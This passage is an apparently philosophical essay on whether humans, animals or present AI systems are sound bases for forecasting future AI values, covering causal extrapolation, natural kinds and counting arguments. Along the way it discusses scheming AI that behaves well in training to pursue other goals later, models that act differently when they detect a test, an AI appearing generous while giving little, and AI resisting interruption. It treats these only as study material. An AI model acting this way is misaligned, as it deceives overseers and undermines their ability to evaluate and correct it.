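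A more recent study, *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (Gerdemann et al., 2023), found that rat liver cells attached glutathione about as well as mouse cells did but still had a lot of DNA damage. It judged the overall pattern of breakdown products in the three species "hardly comparable". This complicates Steel's explanation of why rats are the better model, but is much less of a problem for the conclusion that they are. DNA damage occurs later in the process, so comparing species by that damage can give the right answer even when researchers have misunderstood an earlier stage.

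The method is less good at predicting the size of an effect. Steel suggested that the effect in rats might be a minimum for people, because human cells had shown more DNA damage than rat cells. But a later review, *Aflatoxin B1*, reports the highest levels of damage in rat cells. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's formal result is only that the cause promotes the effect in the target population, provided that at least some members have the mechanism intact. The result also assumes that the cause doesn't have the opposite effect through other routes.

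A trial of the drug TGN1412 shows why other routes matter. The drug activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is the same in people and in the monkeys on which researchers first tested it. Six human volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and had a catastrophic immune reaction. Parkkinen and Williamson report one explanation, that a certain type of immune cell has the receptor in humans but not in monkeys. If so, people shared the mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys but also had another one. Similarly, an AI might share the human route from learning about others to caring about them, but also have been rewarded in training for something incompatible with caring.

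### When the size of the effect matters

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which populations can differ. They can have different amounts of something that changes the size of the effect, that thing can influence the effect differently, or the causal link can be missing altogether. Khosrowi illustrates the first two with an equation:

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

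To apply it to caring, let Y be the number of points a player gives away in a sharing game, X the amount the player has learned from others, and W how much the player depends on other people's approval. W may change how strongly learning leads to giving. The effect of learning is b when W is zero, and each unit of W changes that effect by g, so one more unit of learning changes giving by b + gW. The remaining terms are a starting level, c, and all other influences, v.

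Here are some invented numbers. Suppose b = 2, g = 3 and W = 1 in people, and W is only 0.2 in the AI:

| Assumption about the AI | Calculation | Effect of one unit of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 2 + 3 × 1 | 5 |
| Depends less on approval | 2 + 3 × 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Depends less on approval, and approval has the opposite influence | 2 − 3 × 0.2 | 1.4 |
| No link between learning and giving | 0 | 0 |

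The value of g could be negative for the AI if it learned, from depending on approval, to appear generous while giving little. People may do this too, but the human value of g would already include that effect.

Economists have good methods for correcting for differences in W, which would lower the forecast from 5 to 2.6. Khosrowi argues that this correction helps only if g is the same in both populations. To find g in the AI, researchers would have to vary how much it learns and how much it depends on approval, then measure how much it gives. But that experiment would show the effect of learning directly, so they would no longer need the human figures. Without it, the corrected forecast still relies on an unchecked assumption about g.

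Comparative process tracing might show some link between learning and giving, which would at least rule out the last row. Khosrowi argues that even this is hard when nobody has yet seen the effect in the target.

### Explaining an effect and predicting one

In the aflatoxin case, people had already taken in the poison and some had developed cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because it attributes an observed effect to a cause. In predictive extrapolation, researchers infer what a cause will do in a target where neither the cause nor its effect has yet occurred.

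Khosrowi gives the example of a charity that has reduced malaria in one region by handing out free bed nets. The nets work only if people hang them up, and in some places people use them for fishing instead. The charity wants to know whether the scheme will work in another region, where nobody has nets yet. Existing statistics from that region can't show what share of nets people would hang up, or whether those who hung them would get less malaria. The charity could hand out some nets there to find out, but then it would be measuring the effect directly.

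This argument applies to statistics that researchers gather by observing the target, but Khosrowi suggests other sources of evidence. The charity could test the nets' insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region, or ask residents how they would use a free net. The residents' answers may be unreliable, but they could rule out an obvious failure. Nobody could work out the effect on malaria from the answers alone, so this kind of evidence can support an extrapolation without making it redundant.

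Forecasts about AI include both kinds of extrapolation. If an existing model gives away points in the sharing game, researchers may wonder whether it does so because it learned about people from their writing or because its developers rewarded it for sharing. This is an attributive question, and knowing how people come to care could help researchers decide which stages of the model's training to examine. It is a predictive question whether a system will care about people when nobody has built it yet, and researchers can't collect statistics on how that system behaves.

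### Starting from the AI system

Reiss thinks the problem comes partly from how researchers frame the question. They usually ask whether an experimental result has "external validity", meaning whether it holds outside the experiment. This encourages them to establish a claim about the base first and then look for a way to apply it to the target. Reiss argues they should begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would support it.

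A simple calculation shows why the detour can be a bad bargain. Let p be the probability that studying the target directly gives a hypothesis about it, q the probability that studying the base gives the matching hypothesis there, and r the probability that the result carries over. If we treat these as fixed, the detour is better only when

rq > p.

With r = 0.85 and p = 0.7, studying the base is worthwhile only if it makes the hypothesis about the base at least 82% probable. When researchers can test an AI directly, this is a good argument for doing so instead of reasoning from people.

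Facts about the base can still be useful in Reiss's approach. All the known human carcinogens that researchers have adequately tested on animals have caused cancer in at least one species. So if a chemical causes cancer in people, we should expect it to cause cancer in some animal. Finding that it does supports the hypothesis that it causes cancer in people, even if the animal isn't much like us. The support is weak, because many other chemicals also cause cancer in animals. LaFollette and Shanks cite tests in which rats developed cancer from 19 out of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in people. Reiss therefore says that such a result doesn't justify believing the hypothesis until other evidence has ruled out some of the alternatives.

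Researchers can also use animal results to decide what to look for. Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, caused a very rare liver cancer in rats and mice, and doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Because the cancer is so rare, other causes were unlikely to explain the pattern.

Suppose people tend to give most to those whose circumstances they know in detail. Researchers studying whether a model cares about others could check whether it does the same. If its developers had only rewarded it for sharing in general, that training wouldn't obviously explain such a specific pattern. The model might still be imitating human writing, so researchers would need to test for that separately.

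This approach works less well for systems that don't exist yet. All the evidence about them has to come from other sources, so forecasters need principles that connect that evidence to the future system, like the one connecting human carcinogens to animal results. Nobody seems to have established such a principle for the values of AI systems.

### Present AI systems as a rival base

The extrapolator's circle is less of a problem for present AI systems, because researchers can run, copy and inspect them. They can also train two versions that differ in one respect and compare the results, which they could not do with children. But some conditions are hard to test. It would be reckless to give a model control of a power grid to see what it does, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, as people often do when they know someone is watching.

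It is hard to judge how similar a future AI system will be to humans without already predicting what it will be like, since no one can run or inspect it yet. But forecasters can also start from present AI systems, and the better starting point is whichever shares more with the future system on the features that matter for the question.

Present AI systems are likely to resemble future ones more than humans do in how they are made. If developers keep using similar methods, future systems will also run on computer chips, learn from huge amounts of human writing, and be trained further to behave as a company wants. Both present and future systems can also exist in many copies at once. A forecaster predicting how a future system will treat its copies should start with present systems, because people have no copies.

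Humans may be the better basis for predictions about situations that no AI has yet been in. For example, a forecaster may want to know whether an agent that behaved well while others could stop it will still behave well once they can't. History has many examples of people who gained such power. But a ruler may become cruel out of fear of rivals or a desire for status, and those motives may have no counterpart in an AI. A forecaster using comparative process tracing would find out which motives caused people's behavior before applying the historical record to AI.

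Reiss's calculation helps compare the two bases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim about people is 95% certain but has only a 50% chance of carrying over to a future AI, while the matching claim about present systems is 80% certain and has a 70% chance of carrying over. Multiplying gives 47.5% for humans and 56% for present systems. Even complete certainty about people would raise the human figure only to 50%. So being much better studied is not enough to make humans the better base.

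Findings about present systems may also be unlikely to carry over to future ones. Steel discusses interventions that change the causal structure itself, using an example from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first almost everyone was better off. But landowners then had to harvest quickly between crops, and found it better to rent machines than to hire workers. This hurt wages and reduced the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to keep the workers' goodwill. Researchers studying the village before the project would have seen that landowners were generous, but not that their generosity depended on needing labour. Similarly, if a present AI is helpful partly because it can achieve little without people, a more capable successor that needs people less might stop being helpful.

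Developers can build a new AI to resemble one they have already tested, which gives forecasters an advantage over toxicologists, who cannot make humans more like rats. The US government used a similar approach when it auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994. Economists compared possible rules in laboratory experiments, the real auction followed the rules that had worked best, and the results were as expected. Reiss notes that this works only to the extent that people can make the target match the experiment. Developers who want a more capable system have to change something, and the change might also affect its values.

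They can make the change in small steps and test the system after each one. Each forecast then covers only a small change, and its success or failure helps improve the next. But LaFollette and Shanks's objection about representative samples applies too, since a good record over many small steps is weak evidence about a large one.

Forecasters can also use humans and present systems together. Parkkinen and Williamson describe how scientists similarly combined evidence from different species before they understood how cholesterol damages arteries. Feeding cholesterol to rabbits hardened their arteries, and later experiments found the same in several other species, though not in rats or dogs. The more the species differed from each other, the less likely it was that the result came from some peculiarity of rabbits.

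Humans and present AI systems are very different, so a trait that both developed independently might be especially likely to appear in future systems. But language models learn from human writing, so they may show the trait only because they copied it from us. In that case, finding it in both is little more evidence than finding it in one. Researchers could check by training a model on text that leaves out examples of the trait and seeing whether it still appears.

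## Predicting a new kind of thing from data about the same world

People who use humans to forecast AI can also give a more general reply to both charges of circularity, which is that the same reasoning would rule out every forecast. Nobody seems to have published this reply in full, but a reconstruction might run:

1. Every forecast about something unobserved relies on data from the one world we have, described in terms that people chose.
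2. If that disqualified a forecast, no forecast would be any good.
3. Some forecasts about new things succeed.
4. So relying on data about humans does not, by itself, disqualify a forecast about AI.

Chemistry has a famous example of the third step. Dmitri Mendeleev had arranged the known elements in a repeating pattern, which left a gap below aluminium. In 1871 he predicted that an undiscovered element would fill it, with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and is 5.9 times as dense as water.

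Mendeleev had no gallium to examine, so he couldn't check that it was similar enough to the elements he knew. He also described it with measures based on familiar substances such as water. But his prediction could still have been wrong, and it turned out to be correct.

This reply works against critics who object to any use of human data, but few do. LaFollette and Shanks, for instance, objected to relying on rats, not to forecasting in general. A critic can accept all four steps and still think humans are a bad basis for predicting what AI systems will value.

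Another problem with the reply is that it applies equally to toasters. They come from the same world as AI systems, and people chose the terms for describing them too. If sharing a world were enough to justify a forecast, we could predict that AI systems will be indifferent to people because toasters are.

Toasters support some forecasts about AI. A toaster stops when someone unplugs it, and we can infer that a computer with no other source of power will stop too, because we know that both run on electric current and that such machines stop without it. A forecaster who starts from humans needs a similar reason to expect a particular trait to carry over to AI.

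Philosophers have tried to state one general principle that would justify all inferences from known cases to new ones. John Stuart Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, objects that the world is uniform in only a few respects. A principle has to specify those respects to be usable, but then it no longer covers every case. Bertrand Russell's later version, for example, ruled out causes that act at a distance. If all induction depended on that version, nobody could learn from experience in a world with such causes. The fact that humans and AI share a world is true but too vague to use, since it doesn't help us choose between people and toasters as a basis for predicting AI.

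### Random samples

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways of reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. We can draw a random sample, or we can rely on the cases being of the same kind, a group whose members share many features for a common underlying reason.

Suppose a pollster picks 1,000 adults at random from a country and finds that 300 own a bicycle. About 30% of all adults there probably own one, give or take three percentage points. This inference works even if the adults have nothing deeper in common, and it works for any property, even one as odd as "owns a bicycle or was born on a Tuesday".

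*Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) sets out two conditions under which generalizing from a sample works even for very contrived properties. Every possible sample of the chosen size must be equally likely, and being in the sample must not change whether something has the property. "Grue" fails the second condition, because whether a green emerald is grue depends on whether anyone has examined it before a certain date.

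Forecasts from humans to AI break the first condition because humans weren't drawn at random from a collection of minds that included future AI systems. Everyone in the sample belongs to one species, and AI systems had no chance of being picked. This is like polling one village and applying the result to another country. Polling more villagers would make the estimate for the village more accurate without making the village more representative of that country.

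Tests on AI systems can break the second condition. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, being sampled changes its behaviour, and even a million randomly chosen tests would give a wrong estimate of how it behaves elsewhere.

One argument for doing without random sampling is that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so ours probably does too. Donald Williams and David Stove developed an argument of this type to justify induction in general. Campbell and Franklin defend it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, though they acknowledge that it has not won wide acceptance. Even if it is sound, it is hard to apply to humans as a sample of minds. The argument is a statistical syllogism about samples, and knowing that this sample all comes from one species undercuts the inference, just as learning about the Ayn Rand Society undercuts the guess that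 Petersen is a socialist.

### Facts that allow us to generalise

A chemist can learn the melting point of bismuth from one pure piece, without a random sample of the world's bismuth. If the piece melts at 271°C, the chemist can conclude that the rest does too. But one piece of wax that melts at 91°C is a poor guide to other wax. Both inferences go from "some" to "all", and Mill thought that anyone who could explain why some such inferences are reliable and others aren't would have solved the problem of induction.

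Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that facts about the subject matter make an inference good, not its logical form, and calls this a material theory of induction. These facts can have exceptions, so an inference based on them can still be wrong. Sulphur, for instance, is an element with several solid forms that melt at different temperatures.

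Norton (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, shows that very little material can support a general claim when the right facts are known. Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue, through thousands of rounds of crystallisation, to get a few tenths of a gram of radium. She reported that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. She meant this to apply to radium chloride in general, and Ernest Rutherford repeated the general claim in 1913, although hardly anyone had seen the substance.

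Curie could do this because of a century of work on crystals. René Just Haüy had proposed that each crystalline substance consists of tiny units with one shape. If that were always true, a single good crystal would be enough to establish the form of all crystals of that substance. Chemists later found exceptions, such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond, so they could say only that a substance generally has one characteristic form. Comparing radium with barium reduced the risk of missing a second form, because the two elements are so alike chemically that if radium chloride had one, barium chloride would probably have a matching one.

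The inference also depended on describing the crystals in the right way. Salt forms eight-sided crystals when it grows in the presence of urea, so a chemist who finds a perfectly cubic grain of table salt can't conclude that all salt crystals are cubes. But both shapes belong to the cubic system, which has three axes of equal length at right angles to each other. Crystallographers took generations to find this description, which applies to the other grains as well as the first.

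Forecasters may similarly need to describe human traits more abstractly before applying them to AI. Most people like sugar, but a system that doesn't eat is unlikely to. A more abstract claim might be that learners come to value the things that regularly led to reward while they were learning. This could be true of both a child given sweets and an AI rewarded for finishing tasks. Evidence about people would support the claim for AI only if the two kinds of learning were alike in the relevant way.

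A rule that we may generalise only about natural kinds wouldn't help us decide when to generalise, because, as Norton points out, people often define a natural kind as a class that we can safely generalise about. A chemist who generalises about bismuth needs to know something about bismuth, and calling it a natural kind doesn't supply that knowledge.

Norton also separates whether an inference is good from whether anyone knows that it is. If some fact connects human learning to AI learning, an inference from one to the other is good even if nobody has discovered that fact. So humans may be a good guide to AI even if the extrapolator's circle keeps forecasters from knowing it.

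A good inference is of little use to forecasters if they can't tell that it is good. Curie could draw on the work of earlier crystallographers, who had compared many substances. To predict that an AI will care about people because it learns from them, a forecaster would need a similarly well-supported generalisation, such as that minds that learn mostly by imitation usually come to share the concerns of those they imitate. We have some evidence about this from children, but they also inherit human instincts, and nobody knows how much of the result comes from imitation and how much from instinct.

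### Kinds without exact definitions

Bismuth can be defined simply as the element whose atoms have 83 protons. Nobody expects a definition that simple for minds, but a kind may not need one. Boyd (1991) argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that many scientific kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He calls these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady.

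Boyd's main example is biological species. Most tigers have stripes and four legs and eat meat, but a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger, and no list of features fits every tiger and nothing else. The features occur together because tigers breed with each other and pass on genes from a shared pool, so a zoologist who has studied a few tigers knows a lot about the others. The same process can make the boundary of a species vague, because new species develop through populations that are partway between the old species and the new one. Boyd thinks a definition sharp enough to sort every such animal would misdescribe this process.

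The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, rather than nature, determine which things belong to such clusters. Boyd replies that it depends on the cluster. People can define "fish fork" more or less as they please, but they have to discover what a gene is, because they use the concept to explain and predict things. Being legally married in New York is a mixed case, because it depends partly on consent, a real psychological state, and partly on rules about who counts as a member of the clergy.

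"AI" seems to be a mixture too. Companies and journalists choose which products to call AI, and the choice changes with fashion. But large neural networks that developers train on similar text by similar methods may have a lot in common whatever anyone calls them, so a forecaster would do better to generalise about those networks than about everything called AI.

Hacking also pointed out that people change in response to how others categorize them. Something similar could happen with AI systems, because they learn from text that includes descriptions of AI. If most of those descriptions portray AI as humanlike, later models might become more humanlike. Boyd answers that a label affects its object only through ordinary causes, which researchers can study. In this case, they could compare models trained with and without those descriptions.

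Boyd's account changes the question of whether humans and AI systems belong together. In people, intelligence comes with language, fear of injury, attachment to family and a need for sleep. Genes, bodies and a long childhood keep these traits together. An AI with some of the traits but none of those causes might not have the rest. So the forecaster has to ask, for each trait, which of its causes the AI shares.

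### Do humans and AI systems form a kind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, denies that even AI systems alone form a natural class. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He argues that humans do form a natural class, because members of a species that reproduces sexually must share the same brain design. AI designers face no such limit, so two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. People and petunias inherit some of the same molecular machinery, including an enzyme that makes fuel for cells and has hardly changed in two billion years.

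One reader objected that sharing a component is a poor measure of similarity. English novels and English menus all contain the word "the", but an English novel is more like a Russian novel than like a menu. Boyd's account suggests the same answer, since the enzyme would make people and petunias alike in how their cells get energy but has no bearing on whether they care about anyone.

The duck comparison is also about every AI that anyone could build, while most forecasts are about the much smaller group that companies are likely to build. Engineers can say a good deal about the next bridge, even though bridges could take many bizarre forms, because builders work with familiar materials and want the bridge to carry traffic.

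The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more specific argument against grouping AI with humans. He objects to the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. Animals descend from a long line of individuals that each had one body and had to survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems don't have this history. If that history is what made capable animals want to survive, we have no reason to expect a capable AI to want to survive too.

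The strength of this evidence depends on why people want to stay alive. Some enjoy being alive, and evolution could explain that. But a tired old novelist may want to live only long enough to finish a book. That motive comes from having a plan that requires staying alive, and an AI with a long-term plan could have it too. So human behavior might be a reasonable guide to whether AI systems will resist being interrupted while working, but a poor guide to whether they will mind being switched off once the work is finished.

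A commenter on Steinhardt's post about thought experiments argued that human-like AI belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, because general AI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, and humans are the things we know that think. He added that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had been right about important matters. They had predicted that networks modelled loosely on the brain would succeed, and that AI would need a long education and share many human limitations.

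Steinhardt replied that he doesn't much like humans as a reference class, because the class contains only one data point. He also suspected that people already rely on intuitions about humans without noticing, and so need to deliberately consider other comparisons.

The argument from thinking assumes that things that think have many other features in common, as samples of bismuth do. They might instead differ in those features, as waxes do, and more data points wouldn't fill this gap in the argument. The past successes that the commenter listed are mostly about how AI systems learn and what they find hard. They are some evidence that people and neural networks learn in similar ways, but the commenter accepted that concern for others depends partly on emotional machinery that an AI's designers would have to put in.

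*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* defends human comparisons but gives a similar warning. It argues that people have sophisticated innate mechanisms that produce and maintain kindness, and that these are weaker or missing in the 5–10% of people considered sociopathic or psychopathic and in every AI system built or conceived so far. Since sociopaths can still be clever, inferring kindness from intelligence in a machine is risky.

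Humans and AI systems seem to be the same kind of thing for some predictions but not for others. Both learn from examples, so we might expect both to do badly in situations unlike any they have met. Only humans have had to raise children, so traits that depend on raising children are much less likely to appear in AI systems. It is hard to say whether AI systems will care about others, because caring may depend on both learning and instinct.

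### One species or billions of learners

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that humans provide billions of data points, rather than one, on how the rewards a learner gets during training shape what it ends up valuing. Evolution produced humans only once, but each person learns separately, with a slightly different brain and different experiences. Pope thinks these individual cases are also more relevant to AI than evolution is, because training changes the network that does an AI's thinking, much as experience changes a person's brain. Evolution changes only genes, which then influence how the brain learns.

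Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight on this question and evolution about 4%. He later shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning. Steinhardt gave humans much less weight, but on the broader question of what future AI systems will be like.

Pope grants that people cover only a tiny part of the range of possible learners. A reader asked him whether a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society would end up with human values. Pope answered that it would probably value very different things because it would lack human reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that determine what feels good or bad. So observing billions of people may show how values develop in minds with human reward circuitry without showing how they would develop in the snake.

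A formula that Norton discusses helps to explain why. Let H be the claim that every mind that learns from others comes to care about them, and suppose, unrealistically, that all n people we examine do care. Let q be the chance that any one of them would care if H were false. Then the odds on H after examining them are

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (1 / qⁿ) × P(H) / P(not H),

where E is the evidence from the n people. If the odds were even beforehand and q is one half, ten caring people raise them to 1,024 to 1.

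The formula assumes that if H is false, whether each person cares is independent, like a separate coin toss. But people might all care because they inherited the same instincts. In that case, if one of them cares, the other nine almost certainly will too. The chance of finding ten caring people when H is false is then about one half instead of one in 1,024, so the odds on H rise only to 2 to 1 and would stay there even if we examined eight billion people.

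Norton criticizes calculations like this one because he thinks their numbers are usually invented and that they distract from the harder work of finding the right description. The numbers here are invented too, and are useful only for showing that the value of each extra person depends on why people care.

#### A worked example

A second calculation shows how this affects a forecast of an amount. Imagine scoring generosity based on how many points a mind gives away in a long game. The score has no upper or lower limit, and is negative for a mind that takes points from others. Suppose humans average 70 and we want to predict the average for another kind of mind.

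Assume that the averages for different kinds of mind follow a bell curve around some common mean, with a standard deviation of t. We have no idea beforehand what the common mean is. Since humans are typically about t away from it, our estimate of the common mean is 70 with a standard deviation of t. The new kind will also differ from the common mean by about t. The two uncertainties are independent, so we add their squares:

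t² + t² = 2t².

The standard deviation of the forecast is therefore √2 × t, and the range with a 95% chance of containing the new kind's average is

70 ± 1.96 × √2 × t, or about 70 ± 2.77t.

If kinds of mind differ little (t = 5), the range is about 56 to 84, which is a useful forecast. If they differ a lot (t = 50), the range is about −69 to 209, so the new kind could be far more generous than people or take everything it can get.

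So far this treats the human average as known exactly. If we have measured only n people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, we also have to add 15²/n to the square of the uncertainty. This makes very little difference:

| How much kinds differ | 95% range after measuring 100 people | 95% range after measuring 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| t = 5 | 55.8 to 84.2 | 56.1 to 83.9 |
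| t = 50 | −68.6 to 208.6 | −68.6 to 208.6 |

Measuring everyone alive instead of a hundred people narrows the first range by about half a point and doesn't noticeably narrow the second. The second forecast depends almost entirely on t, which can't be estimated by measuring more humans because it measures how much kinds of mind differ from each other, and humans are only one kind. The spread of 15 among people can't be used in place of t, since individual people could vary a lot while all kinds had nearly the same average, or the other way round.

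Measuring a second kind of mind would help, but it would still leave t very uncertain. If the second kind's average were 60, the natural estimate of t would be about 7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to about 226. With ten kinds spread out to the same degree, the interval would run from about 5 to 13. Mendeleev was in a much better position than someone forecasting AI from humans, because he knew more than sixty elements and could see how their properties changed from one to the next.

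Animals are an obvious source of other kinds. Freitas-Groff's comparison of the extinctions caused by humans and by other great apes suggests that kinds can differ a lot. But *Anchor Weights for ML* gives non-human animals a weight of only 0.1, even less than it gives humans, partly because animals are hard to study and partly because Steinhardt expects future AI to be more capable than people. Animals also share ancestors with us, so a value of t based on them might be too small for a group that includes machines. Present AI systems don't share our ancestry, but those that learn from human writing may resemble us for that reason, so a value of t based on them might also be too small.

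#### What variation among people can show

A forecaster can sometimes narrow the range without measuring more kinds by finding out what causes the trait. The calculation treats the new kind as a random draw from all kinds. If researchers learned that generosity depends mainly on some feature of learning that the AI shares with humans, they could expect its score to be closer to the human one. Comparative process tracing is one way to look for such shared causes.

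Pope's billions of learners are most useful here. People differ in how much affection they received as children, whom they learned from and how strongly they respond to approval. Researchers can study how each of these affects generosity, with every person as a separate case. Their findings might apply to an AI that differs from the average person in the same respects.

People who learned from others in the ordinary way but have weak social instincts are especially informative, because their situation is closer to the AI's than a typical person's is. A few hundred of them could show more about what learning achieves without those instincts than another billion typical people could. They would still be an imperfect match, because they have some social instincts and the AI has none.

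But humans are a single data point on the effects of causes that all people share. Everyone has a body, and everyone was once a helpless infant that adults had to look after, so researchers can't find out what these experiences contribute to generosity by comparing people who had them with people who didn't.

Pope makes a similar argument about evolution. He thinks evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because none of them had the concept of genetic fitness. They therefore didn't differ in how much they valued it, and natural selection can only act on differences. Human data has the same limitation for predicting how a mind would turn out without a body or a childhood, because all humans have had both.

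## Whether "all possible minds" is a better starting point

Some forecasters try to avoid these limits by starting from all possible minds, which they call mind space, instead of from humans. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) draws mind space as a huge sphere in which everyone who has ever lived fits into a tiny dot. A larger area around the dot contains minds that are smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people, and a larger one around that contains whatever they might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains all other minds, including AI systems too strange for any of these groups.

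Yudkowsky drew the picture to warn against generalising about all minds. If a complete description of a mind can take up to a trillion bits, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible minds, and any one of them could disprove a claim that every mind has some property or prove a claim that at least one does. So mind space probably contains kind minds, cruel ones and minds that want only to make paperclips, but we can't infer from this which of them anyone will build. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, concedes that this reasoning would apply equally well to any property of a mind. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* adds that we can still ask what most designs are like, and some forecasters have used the answer to estimate what AI will be like.

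### The counting argument

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because most members of a space of possibilities have it. Applied to the goals of AI, it runs:

1. A very capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals would be good for people if the AI achieved them.
3. We have no strong reason to think that training favours that fraction.
4. So a very capable AI will probably have a goal that is bad for people.

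The usual defence of the first premise is a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so wanting something pointless needn't make it less clever. Many critics of the counting argument accept the premise. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, calls it roughly correct and notes that very smart people sometimes want nonsensical things.

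*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, defends the second premise. It argues that human values are complicated and that getting them 90% right might lose nearly everything we care about. In its example, aliens who share almost all our values but are much less easily bored might spend most of their resources replaying a single excellent experience with slightly different colours.

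Most of the dispute is about the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Having no reason to expect friendly goals makes them unlikely only if we also assume that goals are about equally likely when we know nothing that favours any of them. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of indifference. It works for dice because people make them so that each side comes up equally often, as Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, but nobody has designed AI training to make all goals equally likely.

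### Bertrand's paradox

The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the principle of indifference can give several answers to one question. In his example, an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is then drawn at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

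- Choose the two ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a random radius, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
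- Choose the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options as equally likely, and none is obviously the right way to draw a chord at random. The question has no answer until someone says how to draw the chord. If the chords came from throwing straws onto a circle painted on the floor, we could estimate the answer by throwing a few thousand straws and counting.

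A "random mind" has the same problem. Suppose caring about people takes ten features, such as noticing distress and wanting to relieve it. If we flip a coin for each feature, 1 mind in 1,024 will care. But perhaps a mind that learns any of these features from people nearly always learns the other nine. If we flip one coin for the whole package, half of all minds will care. Both methods are random and include caring and uncaring minds, but the second makes caring about five hundred times as likely.

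In May 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's paradox to AI, comparing the space of possible minds to a map. On the common Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though it is far smaller. Similarly, when we describe future AI systems only by their goals, the share that looks dangerous depends partly on how we chose to describe them.

### Whether every reasonable method gives the same answer

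Someone who uses the counting argument can answer the paradox by naming a method. Arbital's *Random utility function* does this. It imagines writing each goal as a computer program that scores possible outcomes, and gives a goal U the weight

2^(−K(U)),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. Each extra bit halves the weight. A goal whose program is 100 bits longer than another's is therefore about 10^30 times less likely. If human values really need a long program, almost no goals drawn this way will be close to them.

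This gives "random" a definite meaning, but no developer chooses an AI's goal by drawing a program this way. The entry warns that a random goal in this sense is not the same as the goal of an agent picked at random from those that exist. So the calculation might be correct and still have little bearing on the next AI a company trains.

A commenter in the 2026 exchange had a better reply. We may not know the right way to draw minds, but almost any reasonable way makes friendly goals rare unless we deliberately build in a lot of specific information. If so, it doesn't matter much which way is right. Bertrand's example shows the appeal of this argument. Someone who couldn't choose between his three answers could still safely reject a probability of one in a million.

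The post's author answered that this was another counting argument. It counts ways to draw minds instead of minds, and again assumes that what holds for most of them probably holds for the real one. As an analogy, he considered every possible set of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse. Most of those creatures would have no legs, and many would be little more than blobs of brain. But it turned out not to be very hard for natural selection to produce clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us, and we can't find out by counting possible designs.

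I̶t̶ is hard to find a way of drawing minds that favours friendliness without anyone putting information about people into it.

The commenter was right about that, but developers do put such information in when they train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Using made-up numbers as an illustration, he guessed that a random superintelligent network would have about 1 chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, that one built from a model trained on human text might have a 20% chance, and that further training might raise this to 50%. An estimate like this depends far more on what training does than on the original count, which hardly affects the result.

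### A network that learns to add

Belrose and Pope tested this style of reasoning on a case where we know what happened. They were challenging a counting argument about scheming that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. He argued that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while behaving well for its own sake requires fairly specific goals, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

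Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that assigns one of those sums to every pair, correctly or not, is a function, and there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

such functions. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on only 992 of the problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992, and nearly all of them get most of the other problems wrong. If training picked one of these at random, the network would almost certainly be useless on new problems. In fact it learned to add numbers it had never seen.

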